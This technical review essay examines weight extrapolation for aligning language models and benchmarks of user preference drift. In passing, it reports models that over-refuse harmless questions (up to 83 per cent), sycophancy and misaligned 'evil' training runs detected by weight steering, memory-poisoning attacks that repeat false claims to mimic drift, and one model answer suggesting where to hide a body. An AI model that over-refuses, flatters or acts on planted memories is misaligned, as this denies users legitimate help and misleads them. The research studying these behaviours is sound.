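The gains are also larger than a straight-line estimate, which multiplies the gain from each kind of training by its strength and adds the results. For Llama 1, helpfulness training added 3.63 points and harmlessness training added 2.81. At respective strengths of 0.5 and 1.75, the estimated total gain is 6.7 points, but the measured gain was 12.8. For Gemma, neither kind of training raised the helpfulness score, so the same method gives a slight fall, but the score rose by 3.8. In the ExPO experiments on Zephyr, the straight-line estimate was too high.

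Liu conjectures that extrapolation lets the model escape a local optimum in which ordinary training gets stuck. Another possible explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores for something that extrapolation exaggerates, such as length. In one published example, PEO's answer is about twice as long as the harmlessness model's, and the scores are not adjusted for length. Liu also trained a model on pairs in which one response was both more helpful and more harmless, but didn't extrapolate it. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much the second direction adds beyond extrapolation alone.

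The same example does show a benefit of extrapolation. When a user asked how to hide a dead body, the Llama 3 model trained for harmlessness advised discretion and suggested hiring a professional. The average of the two models recommended the boot of a car, while PEO's version told the user to report the death to the authorities. Harmlessness training had evidently changed the model too little to produce this answer, and a larger change in the same direction may have been enough.

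Another example is less convincing. When asked for the home address of a company's founder, PEO's version of Llama 1 declined, citing privacy, and gave the address of the company's headquarters instead. The helpfulness model had given a home address and said it was also the headquarters. The published text hides the street numbers, so readers can't tell whether the two addresses are the same, and the refusal may have done little to protect the founder's privacy.

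The "dynamic adaptation" Liu promises means changing the coefficients after training. No experiment involves preferences that change over time, and Liu leaves training over several rounds to future work.

The results are thin evidence even about users who differ from one another. The curves showing a range of compromises come from the same 1,000 instructions that guided the search. On the five new test sets, Liu reports one all-purpose compromise for each base model. A stricter test would fix the requested mixtures in advance and check whether the method can meet each one. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a fixed grid of 31 mixtures of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Three of them contain only one quality, because a method that does badly on those isn't responding to the request.

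PEO also provides no rule for turning a request into coefficients. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the user writes the mixture at the start of the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", to a single model trained to follow such instructions. This removes the need to search for coefficients, but users can still only mix qualities chosen before training.

### Directions from opposite models

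PEO measures each direction from the reference model, so the direction includes everything the model picked up in training. One way to isolate a quality better is to train a second model to do the opposite and subtract its weights from the first model's. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train one model with DPO on pairs in which the more helpful response wins, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The *preference vector* for helpfulness is the difference between the two models' weights, θ₊ − θ₋. They make a second vector for harmlessness, then add both to the reference model with separate coefficients.

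To see what the subtraction removes, split each weight change into two parts. Let s be the part that both models have in common and p the part that distinguishes them:

θ₊ − θ₀ = s + p and θ₋ − θ₀ = s − p

Subtracting gives 2p, so the shared part, s, drops out. The shared part might include adjustment to the topics or format of the training data, which both models see. If the two changes are equally long and the cosine similarity between them is c, the shared part makes up (1 + c)/2 of the squared length of each. Liang and colleagues measured similarities between −0.47 and −0.71 in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which puts the shared part at 14 to 27 per cent. The preference vector is in this sense cleaner than a direction measured from the reference model, which includes the shared part.

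But the subtraction can't remove an incidental feature that differs between the winning and losing responses. If the more helpful responses in the data are usually longer, swapping the labels also reverses the preference for length, so that preference stays in p.

Liang and colleagues compared their vectors with directions taken from the positive models alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, using both models raised the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25, which they take as support for subtracting opposites. However, the full vector is 2p, so adding it once moves the model about twice as far along p as the positive-only direction does, and also leaves out the shared part. Part of the gain may therefore come from extrapolating. The comparison didn't include a doubled positive-only direction, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

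With preference vectors, a developer could also follow a reversed preference by changing the sign of a coefficient, once someone has noticed the reversal. When Liang and colleagues varied the two coefficients from −1 to 1 on Llama 3.1 8B, the scores moved smoothly in the expected directions, and negative values made the model less helpful or less harmless. The developer could move in either direction because the opposite models, unlike an ordinary pair of checkpoints, were trained on both sides of the reference model.

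A new quality takes more work. Liang and colleagues added directions for honesty and for supportive counselling to Llama 3.2 3B. These are the scores from a separate preference model for each quality:

| Directions added to the reference model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
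| The same two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

All four scores end up above those of the reference model, but the directions interfere with one another. Adding counselling lowered the honesty score below its starting point, while adding honesty raised helpfulness by almost a point. A separate measure of overlap between the directions rose from 0.41 with two directions to 2.33 with four. The claim that this works without retraining also needs qualifying, because although the developer can leave the existing directions alone, each new quality requires its own preference data and two more training runs.

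This study checks for side effects more thoroughly than the others covered here. The models maintained their accuracy on a common-sense test at moderate coefficients. The preference-vector version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 10 per cent of 817 harmless factual questions, compared with 19 and 21 per cent for two methods based on reinforcement learning and about 7 per cent for two single-objective DPO baselines. The preference-vector version of Mistral 7B refused 26 per cent.

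The result depends heavily on how the opposite models are trained. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Harmlessness scores rose for all three models and helpfulness scores for two of them, but the models now refused 70 to 83 per cent of the harmless questions. The PPO directions were also hard to reproduce. Across three random seeds, the helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.257, compared with 0.999 for DPO. The positive and negative PPO changes were each much more consistent, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.87. This would happen if PPO changed both models in mostly the same way, so that subtracting one change from the other left mainly noise.

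*Contrastive weight steering*, published at ICLR 2026, applies the same subtraction to traits for which a developer has only a narrow set of examples. The researchers ask a model simple questions, first with an instruction to show a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then with an instruction to show its opposite. They remove the instructions, use LoRA to fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. They can add the resulting direction to the original model or to other models fine-tuned from it.

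The sycophancy direction changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone, even on questions quite unlike those used to build it. The researchers also trained a model on school mathematics in a way that taught it never to refuse. When they added a direction built from a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests, the model refused more harmful questions disguised as mathematics problems. Adding the direction was not the only remedy, since including some refusals in the original training also generalised surprisingly well. The researchers checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and they say a fuller picture would need broader ones.

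Neither study compares the gap between opposite models with the gap between successive checkpoints of a product, but there are good reasons to expect the opposite models to give a cleaner direction. Opposite models have the same starting point and are trained in the same way on closely matched data, whereas the gap between two releases also reflects anything else the developer changed.

The drawback is that the developer has to know which quality to isolate. A pair of models trained for and against brevity can only isolate brevity, whereas the difference between successive checkpoints can include a change in preferences that nobody has identified. A developer might combine the two methods by using cosine similarity to check how much of last season's weight change was about brevity and how much was something else. In contrastive weight steering, researchers used cosine similarity to check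 whether a training run had moved a model along a direction associated with "evil" behaviour. With a few exceptions, this identified the runs that had produced misaligned models.

### Moving along a trade-off

Changing a model's mixture of qualities may improve one quality while weakening another. Some users want that trade, but it differs from improving both. *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a 2026 study of models trained to solve programming problems, shows the difference clearly.

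A program can fail such a problem by giving a wrong answer or crashing, which the study calls a correctness failure, or by running out of time or memory, which it calls a resource-limit failure. The researchers trained several copies of the same fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, changing only the tests that determined the reward. The loosest tests rewarded any program that worked on very small inputs, even if it was slow. The strictest rewarded only programs that passed every test, including those with large inputs. The researchers then drew a line through a loosely trained model (λ = 0) and a strictly trained one (λ = 1), and ran all the models' programs on a full set of tests.

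On hard problems, resource-limit failures fell and correctness failures rose as λ increased. This trend continued past both trained models. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5. Outside this range it dropped, mostly because the models used up their token allowance before producing a usable answer. The same pattern appeared when the 32-billion-parameter model wrote programs directly, could run Python, or worked in a terminal. A 7-billion-parameter model showed it too, but over a narrower range of λ.

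Some resource-limit failures could have been incorrect programs that ran out of time before giving a wrong answer. The researchers therefore reran these programs with 100 times the time limit and had another language model judge those that still didn't finish. They reclassified between 5 and 32 per cent of the failures as correctness failures, depending on the setting, but the trade-off remained.

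Extrapolation produced models that none of the training runs had, and it gave control over how programs failed, but it did not make the model solve more problems. On the 141 problems that both the λ = 2 model and the strictly trained model solved, the λ = 2 model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, and 1.30 times as fast where the strict model's program took more than a second. However, λ = 2 is outside the range in which the solve rate held steady, so the faster programs may come with fewer solutions overall.

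Which end of the line is better depends on the user. Someone who processes millions of records needs efficient programs, but a user with a short list may be better off with a slow program that works. Of the programs that had hit a resource limit, 16 to 40 per cent passed every test when given the extra time. For the user with the short list, a λ below 0 might be sensible, even though it counts as a step backwards under the training rewards.

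Although the solve rate stays flat, the set of solved problems changes with λ. With ten attempts at each hard problem, the models solved 24 per cent of the problems at every λ, 29 per cent at none, and the other 47 per cent at only some settings. Luck probably accounts for part of this, but neighbouring settings had more than 80 per cent of their solved problems in common and the most distant ones only about 55 per cent, which luck alone wouldn't explain. The researchers used this variety by dividing 250 attempts among five models on the line. This raised the chance of at least one success by 3.3 per cent over the best single model, though they had picked the five using the same problems.

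On Llama 3.1 8B, the preference vectors of Liang and colleagues scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness. Bi-factorial preference optimisation, which trains for both qualities in a single DPO run, scored lower on both, at 0.74 and −1.59. An average of two models trained by reinforcement learning scored 1.81 and 5.57. The preference vectors were therefore slightly more helpful than the averaged model but much less harmless, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Human judges found a similar trade-off. On helpfulness, they preferred the preference-vector model's answers in 78 per cent of its comparisons, against 38 per cent for the averaged model, but on harmlessness the figures were 52 and 59 per cent.

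PEO's scores mostly show gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness, which would be more valuable than a trade-off between them if the gains held up with other judges. But in its sensitivity tests, giving more weight to helpfulness made the model less harmless at most settings. The two rose together only when the extra weight on harmlessness was about 0.75.

A trade-off also undermines the usual way of choosing how far to extrapolate, which in ExPO is to keep the candidate with the highest average score. The programming models between λ = −0.5 and 1.5 have such similar solve rates that a developer would have almost no reason to prefer one on that basis. If a user went from needing quick scripts for small files to needing programs for millions of records, the solve rate would not show that a different λ was now the right one.

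## How do people's preferences change over time?

A programmer who moves from small files to millions of records may never tell the assistant about the change. To follow such a user, a developer needs to know how often preferences change, by how much and in which direction. *Preference drift* is a change over time in what a user or a population prefers. Most data for testing whether language models can follow this drift come from simulated users, but one recent project also surveyed real people repeatedly.

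### Thirteen weeks of ratings

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart, and each time rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some preferences were concrete tastes, such as spicy food or crowded places, and others were broader, such as attitudes to risk, planning and competition.

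To connect preference changes with events, each survey also asked participants to describe something new they planned to do in the next two weeks. They chose six preferences it might affect and rated them. In the following survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

For 470 events that had happened or were under way, participants had given all six ratings both times. Li and colleagues count such an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5 per cent of the events did (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). The ratings that moved that far changed by 3.64 points on average. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

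| Smallest move that counts | Share of events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings that moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

A one-point change may only mean that people use a rating scale slightly differently from one fortnight to the next. Three-point changes are less likely to be noise, although some could be.

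The figures don't show that the events caused the changes. The calculation leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, which would have made a useful comparison. If ratings had changed nearly as often when the planned events didn't happen, the events would explain little. Participants also picked preferences they thought the event might affect, so a preference chosen at random would probably change less often.

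The sample was unusual too. All but one of the 160 participants were between 18 and 39, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. They rated preferences about their own lives, not about an assistant's answers. Someone who starts to like taking risks doesn't necessarily want bolder advice from an assistant.

Even so, the study suggests that large changes in preferences are neither constant nor rare. By the study's definition, these changes affect several preferences at once, so a single preference direction would often not be enough to track them.

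### Whether changes continue or reverse

Extrapolating from past checkpoints to future preferences only makes sense if preferences tend to keep changing in the same direction. The published estimates don't show whether they do, because Li and colleagues measure the absolute size of each change, so a rating that rises from 2 to 5 counts the same as one that falls from 5 to 2.

The dataset contains seven ratings of each of the 52 preferences, so it could show whether a rise between two surveys is usually followed by another rise. A good test would compare changes that have no rating in common, such as the change from the first survey to the second and the change from the third to the fourth. Comparing successive changes would be misleading because they share a rating. Suppose a person's liking for spicy food never changes, and each rating is that fixed level plus independent random noise. If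 one rating is too high, the change before it will be too large and the change after it too small. Under these assumptions, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5, which looks like a strong tendency to reverse even though the person's liking stayed the same.

The scale also limits how far a change can continue. Extrapolation with α = 1 assumes that a change repeats in full, but a 3.64-point move can't happen twice in the same direction on a scale whose ends are six points apart. Even a three-point move can repeat only if the rating starts at one end of the scale, going from 1 to 4 to 7 or from 7 to 4 to 1. Real preferences aren't bounded by a questionnaire's scale, but many have other limits, as preferences about answer length do.

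Participants also predicted their own ratings for the later surveys, which suggests that asking users is another way to learn the direction of a change. But Li and colleagues note that earlier work in economics found that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will, a pattern known as *projection bias*. Users' forecasts might therefore understate how far their preferences will move. Changes in a society's values over centuries could follow clearer trends, but those trends wouldn't show what one person will want next month.

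### Detecting a change that nobody announces

The second part of HorizonBench tests whether language models can work out that a simulated user's preferences have changed. Li and colleagues wrote a program that first specifies each user's preferences and when they change, then has language models write six months of conversations to match. They used the human ratings to set the rate and size of the changes. Each life event in the program has a 15 per cent chance of changing two to five related preferences.

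The user mentions the event without saying what they now prefer. In one example, a restaurant owner first responds well to comforting stories. After a fire at the restaurant and several later events, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies, including a three-step plan and the kind of story she used to like.

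The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens. The preference has changed in 59 per cent of the questions. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five language models all got it wrong without seeing the history, which removed about nine-tenths of the candidates. Because of this filter, a model can score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

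The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten scored below 20 per cent. All 25 were less accurate when the preference had changed. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

These effects are consistent but small. Average accuracy was 25.1 per cent on changed preferences and 27.9 per cent on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from change. The share of errors that were outdated answers also varied with the model that had written the conversations. It was 38.2 per cent on questions generated by OpenAI's o3, and 25.7 and 24.6 per cent on those from the other two generators.

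A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that models fail to infer changes. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations that mattered. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | With the change stated |
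|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5 | 27.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5 | 58.0 | 69.0 |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models weren't simply overlooking the evidence in a long history. Stating the change helped both models, though Astra still got half the questions wrong.

People could usually infer the new preference from the same kind of evidence. Three annotators read the life-event conversation for each of 60 questions, and the majority chose the intended preference on 87 per cent of them. Their task was easier than the models' because they knew the old preference and which quality had changed. On the other 13 per cent, the "correct" answer may not follow clearly from the event.

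Using a standard keyword search to find relevant passages in the history lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent. People talking about a fire or a new job don't mention the preference it affects, so the search found the relevant conversation for only 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than random selection would have.

More frequent evidence of the new preference didn't reliably improve accuracy either. The new preference came up more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories. On questions from two of the three generators, average accuracy was lower in those histories than in the ones where the old preference came up more often.

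### Four kinds of drift

The restaurant owner's change was permanent, but many are not. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, distinguish four kinds of change. CAPTURE is a memory system for AI assistants that has to decide whether a new statement reflects a real change of mind, a passing need or text planted by an attacker. The word counts below are illustrations:

| Kind of change | Definition | Example of preferred answer length |
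|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drift | One event replaces the old preference | 200 words, then 100 from then on |
| Gradual drift | The preference follows an S-shaped curve over three to five pieces of evidence | 198, 188, 150, 112, 102 |
| Recurring drift | The user switches two or three times between two earlier preferences | 200, 100, 200 |
| Context switch | Two preferences hold at once, each in its own setting | 100 in meetings, 200 in design reviews |

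Suppose a developer always forecasts that the last change will repeat. After the abrupt change from 200 words to 100, the forecast is zero words. The forecast is also zero in the recurring case, but the user then goes back to 200. Leaving the model at 100 would have halved the error, from 200 words to 100.

At first, extrapolation works better when the change is gradual. After values of 198 and 188, it forecasts 178, which is closer to the next value of 150 than 188 is. The next forecast, 112, is exactly right. But the change then slows down, and the next forecast is 74 when the user wants 102, so staying at 112 would have been better. Extrapolation helps while a gradual change is speeding up, but the developer has to know when to stop using it.

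In a context switch, a user's preferences depend on the setting and haven't changed over time. A user who spends a week in meetings will seem to want shorter answers, but will still want full ones in the next design review. Averaging the two lengths would give 150 words, which suits neither setting. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it is usually right to apply the new preference only in its own setting and keep the old one elsewhere.

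Recurring drift was the hardest kind of change for all six memory systems in the comparison, and context switches came second. This ranking doesn't measure how often each kind of change happens in real life. The benchmark contains 2,400 episodes from 480 synthetic users. Their initial profiles come from existing datasets, but language models wrote the conversations and a program set when each change occurred. The median gap between messages is eight hours, and no gap exceeds two weeks.

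Hossain and colleagues also recruited 40 people, who each had four to six sessions with an ordinary assistant over two to three weeks. After every session, participants reviewed the preferences the software had extracted and labelled each one genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The study adds natural conversations and, more usefully, users' own judgements about which preferences were meant to last.

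The study used these histories to compare memory systems, and they provide less evidence about drift. The four labels don't separate gradual changes from abrupt or recurring ones, and a few weeks is too short to reveal a preference that returns every winter. Participants also never labelled preferences that the software had missed, which probably include some of the subtlest ones.

An attack can also look like gradual drift in a person's preferences. About a fifth of the successful attacks on CAPTURE repeated a small false claim over many turns, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim to be able to distinguish this from a real gradual change. A developer who extrapolates from the false trend could amplify the attack's effect.

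### Chains of updates written by language models

Testing whether a method can anticipate changes in preferences requires several changes in a row. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such sequences in a benchmark called PersonaMem-Evo, which has 505 questions about ten simulated people.

For most eligible preferences, the program picks one of five types of change and a number of updates from one to five. A language model then writes each new preference, based on the previous one, and a conversation that implies it. In the two most common types, at 30 per cent each, the person either changes their attitude to the same thing or replaces it with something similar. In one chain, a person who enjoys intense hiking avoids it after an injury, then takes up light trail walks after recovering. In another, a person switches from espresso to pour-over coffee and then to matcha. In the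 other three types, the preference comes to depend on circumstances, changes in a detail such as colour, or becomes limited to a season or time of day.

In about a quarter of the questions, the model must infer the trend in a person's preferences and apply it to a new area. With A-Mem, a system that stores memories as linked notes, eight models averaged 47.3 per cent on the whole benchmark, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In one breakdown by question type, accuracy was highest on the trend questions, at 46.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent overall.

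That result doesn't mean that real preferences follow predictable trends. A language model wrote both the chain and the answer that counts as its continuation, so a high score may only reflect agreement between language models about what sounds plausible. The researchers also set the mix of changes and the maximum length of a chain. A method that extrapolates would have looked worse if their program had made people return to old habits more often.

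Some of the changes in these examples hardly resemble movement along a line. The hiker's preference partly reverses. Espresso, pour-over and matcha have no natural order, so "further in the same direction" has no clear meaning for the person who moves between them. A developer could still extend the vector between the weights of two checkpoints trained on such preferences, but the result needn't correspond to any drink the person would like.

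Even the conversations in synthetic data may be unrealistic. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, argue that synthetic conversations are more alike than real ones and that the users in them state their preferences too openly. Their benchmark starts from 2,500 real conversations with chatbots. But they had GPT-5.2 write the follow-up conversations that test whether models can update what they know about a user, so the changes in preference are still synthetic.

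Building a chain of real preference changes would require data on the same people's preferences over many months, with enough repeated ratings to separate trends from noise. The 13-week survey comes closest, but its analysis so far doesn't cover the direction of change.

A method for following a user's preferences therefore has to detect that a preference has changed, learn the direction of the change, and adjust how strongly the model responds. Extrapolation can adjust the strength, but increasing λ does not detect that the restaurant owner now wants a plan instead of a story.

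## Does repeated extrapolation keep up with changing preferences?

A user's preferences can change many times, so a developer who uses extrapolation to follow them would have to repeat it. How well this works depends mainly on whether the developer collects new feedback between extrapolations. The word-count examples and error formulas below are illustrations derived from the extrapolation formula, not published findings.

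### Repetition without new feedback

Suppose a developer has two checkpoints, θ₀ and θ₁, and keeps applying the same rule:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

If the first step was Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, the next is αΔ, then α²Δ, and so on. Every step is a multiple of Δ, so the model never leaves the original line. When α is between 0 and 1, the steps shrink and the total distance from θ₀ approaches

Δ(1 + α + α² + …) = Δ/(1 − α)

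At α = 0.5, the total change approaches 2Δ. In the toy case, training shortened answers from 200 words to 150. If length changed in proportion to the weights, repeated extrapolation would shorten them to 125 words, then 112.5, then about 106, approaching 100. A single extrapolation with α = 1 would reach 100 words. Repeating that extrapolation would remove another 50 words each time, and with α above 1, each step would be larger than the last.

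The rule doesn't depend on the user, so it produces the same sequence whether the user now wants 100 words or 300. The same is true of iterated realignment.

### Training between extrapolations

*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) describes APO, a method that alternates preference training with extrapolation. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. APO then extrapolates from the previous round's trained model through the new one, and the next round of training starts from the result. The extrapolation is a form of momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisation. The final model is the one trained in the last round, without further extrapolation.

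They compared APO at α = 0.3 with ordinary repeated DPO, using Mistral 7B and the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, APO | Characters per answer, DPO | Characters per answer, APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 2,369 | 2,369 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 2,529 | 2,636 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 2,736 | 2,950 |

APO was ahead after the second and third rounds, though chance could partly explain the margins. When the researchers varied α after the first round, the win rate showed no clear pattern: 27.4 at α = 0.1, 25.3 at 0.2, 28.2 at 0.3 and 24.4 at 0.4.

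The same reward model judged every round, so the experiment measures how quickly APO approaches a fixed preference. But one of the paper's theorems shows that the trained policy depends on a weighted sum of the rewards learned in all rounds so far. The latest reward has a weight of 1, the one before it 1 + α, and the one before that 1 + α + α². The weights rise towards 1/(1 − α), the same limit as before, so old feedback counts for more than new feedback even when preferences change.

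Suppose users give three rounds of feedback and then want exactly the opposite. In ordinary repeated DPO, where every round has equal weight, three rounds of opposite feedback reduce the strength of the old preference from 3 to 0. With extrapolation at α = 0.5, the strength starts at 4.25. The first opposite round lowers it only to 4.13, because momentum from earlier rounds offsets most of the correction, and the old preference takes four rounds to disappear.

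### Forecasting when each checkpoint matches the user

A more favourable case for extrapolation is one in which the developer trains a new checkpoint every season and it matches the user perfectly. Say the user's preferred answer length falls from 180 words to 160. With α = 1 the developer forecasts 140 words for the next season, and with α = 0.5 the forecast is 150. These are the errors, in words, for three possible next preferences:

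| User's next preference | Stay at 160 | α = 0.5 (150 words) | α = 1 (140 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 words | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 160 words | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 180 words | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If these are the only possibilities, another 20-word fall must be more likely than not for either forecast to have a smaller average error than staying at 160. We can't tell whether it is from the past alone, even with a perfect record.

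The same reasoning works for changes of any size. Let the change in one season be s₁ and the change in the next be s₂. Assume that changes average zero over time, that each has variance σ², and that successive changes have a correlation of ρ. The forecast adds αs₁ to the present preference, so its error is s₂ − αs₁, which has variance

σ²(1 + α² − 2αρ)

Staying put has an error variance of σ². Extrapolation does better only if α² is less than 2αρ, which means that α must lie between 0 and 2ρ. The best choice is α = ρ, which leaves an error variance of σ²(1 − ρ²). This table gives the error variance as a multiple of σ²:

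| Correlation between successive changes | Stay put | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

Forecasting that the last change will repeat in full is better than forecasting no change only if the correlation is above 0.5. Even the best α helps little when the correlation is weak, reducing the error variance by only 9 per cent at ρ = 0.3.

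A steady trend would strengthen the case for extrapolation. If preferences also move by a fixed amount μ every season, a forecast misses only (1 − α)μ of that movement, while keeping the latest checkpoint misses all of it. The published analysis of HorizonBench's 13-week survey does not include estimates of ρ or μ.

### Noise in the checkpoints

Real checkpoints don't match users perfectly. Training on a different sample of feedback, or with a different random seed, would have given somewhat different weights. Suppose each checkpoint misses the user's preference by an independent random error with variance ν². The forecast is (1 + α) times the latest checkpoint minus α times the one before, so the variance of its noise is

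ν²[(1 + α)² + α²]

The variance of the forecast's random error is 2.5ν² at α = 0.5 and 5ν² at α = 1. If checkpoints are typically off by 10 words, a forecast with α = 1 has about 22 words of random error, not counting any error from unexpected behavior by the user.

This noise can remove most of the benefit of extrapolating a real trend. Suppose a user's preferred length typically changes by 20 words a season, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive changes. With perfect checkpoints, the best α is 0.5, which reduces the error variance by a quarter. When each checkpoint has 10 words of noise, the best α is about 0.17, which reduces the error variance by only 3 per cent. Once ν² exceeds ρσ², here at about 14 words of noise, no positive α reduces it.

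If the developer trained the second checkpoint from the first, the two will share some errors. Subtraction cancels these, so the formula overstates the damage. Fitting a line through many checkpoints, as RELEX does, also reduces noise, but takes longer to reflect a change of direction. The theory behind APO has a similar trade-off, since raising α towards 1 brings the policy closer to its target but magnifies the error from limited data.

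### Choosing α again from fresh feedback

The developer could ask users what they now prefer and choose α to match, instead of forecasting the next preference. After the fall from 180 words to 160, a user who now wants 170 needs α = −0.5, and one who wants 180 again needs α = −1. The developer can move the model back and forth along the line as a user's preference changes, without training any weights. Choosing α may take far fewer judgements than training a new checkpoint, because the feedback has to determine only one number.

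Retuning α can fully match a user's new preference only if that preference lies on the line through the checkpoints. If the cosine similarity between the desired change and the preference direction is 0.9, the best α still leaves the model at 44 per cent of its original distance from the user's preference. At a similarity of 0.5 it leaves 87 per cent, and at zero, changing α can't bring the model any closer.

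In a simulation in *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning from feedback when some users' preferences change, every change happens to stay on the line. For three-quarters of the users, the rewards move in equal steps over three rounds from their original values to the exact reverse. Apart from an added constant, each of these users' rewards is 1/3 of the original after the first round, −1/3 after the second and −1 after the third. In theory, mixtures of two policies with those values of λ would match these users' preferences exactly.

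In the simulation, a forecast that repeated the last change would give the right reward in the second and third rounds. In the fourth it would overshoot to −5/3, because the users had stopped changing and still wanted −1. PEARL's method learns from feedback instead of forecasting. Its average reward fell while preferences were changing, then recovered from 0.589 to 0.641 once they had settled.

The feedback must also include answers that the current model would not normally give. In *PREFER*'s simulation of a reader whose interests shift, a version that added some random variation when choosing which parts of the reviews to summarise gradually moved to the reader's new interest, while a more deterministic version recovered less well. This is probably because a system that keeps showing its current best guess learns little about the alternatives. A developer who retunes α would similarly need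 to show users some answers generated with other values of α.

### Forecasting nine centuries of values

The closest direct test of forecasting concerns societies rather than individuals. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a benchmark for models that try to follow or anticipate changes in values, because they worry about "value lock-in", in which models trained on present-day judgements entrench today's moral mistakes.

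They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on that century's text, making 18 models in total. They then taught the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 conversations chosen to avoid moral opinions and references to any particular period.

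The historical models stand in for the people of their time. A questionnaire scores each model on 19 dimensions, including fairness, loyalty to one's group and how traditional its worldview is. The benchmark compares two models by the cosine similarity between their lists of scores.

An assistant model moves through the centuries in order, learning from each historical model's preferences. It faces three tasks:

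- In PG-Follow, it has to match the values of the current century. The maximum score is 8.
- In PG-Predict, it has the same information, but the score gives more weight to resembling later centuries. The maximum is 45.
- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on how those people's values develop. The maximum is again 45.

The baseline methods, which the researchers call *lifelong* algorithms, retrain the assistant on the current century's preferences at every step. The *extrapolative* algorithms forecast the preferences first:

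1. Each century's model chooses between the same two answers to every question. The algorithm records +1 if it prefers the first and −1 if it prefers the second.
2. For each question, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the most recent labels and reads off its value one or two centuries ahead.
3. The sign of the result determines the preferred answer, and its size determines how many copies of the pair go into the training data, up to five.
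4. RLHF or DPO trains the assistant on the forecast data.

ProgressGym therefore extrapolates preferences rather than weights. It doesn't use the difference between two checkpoints, and every forecast requires another training run, so it lacks ExPO's main practical advantage of extrapolating without further training.

The first-order version forecasts one century ahead by extending a straight line through the last two labels, so the forecast is twice the latest label minus the previous one. If people preferred the first answer in both centuries, the forecast is +1. If they switched from the second answer to the first, the forecast is +3, and the pair appears three times in the training data.

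Extending a line through such labels can't predict a reversal that hasn't already happened. If the user whose preferred length fell from 180 words to 160 always picks the answer closer to that length, they choose a 170-word answer over a 140-word one both times. The forecast therefore still favors the 170-word answer, although the user would choose the shorter one if their preferred length fell to 140 words. Between answers of 150 and 180 words, the user's choice has already switched from the longer to the shorter, and the forecast triples the weight of the shorter answer. Training on many such pairs could still make the model's answers shorter overall.

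The second-order version fits a curve through three labels and extrapolates two centuries ahead, which sometimes gives odd results. If people preferred the second answer in one century and the first answer in the next two, the labels are −1, +1 and +1. The curve through them falls to −5 two centuries after the last label. The assistant would then train on five copies of the preference for the second answer, which people had abandoned two centuries earlier.

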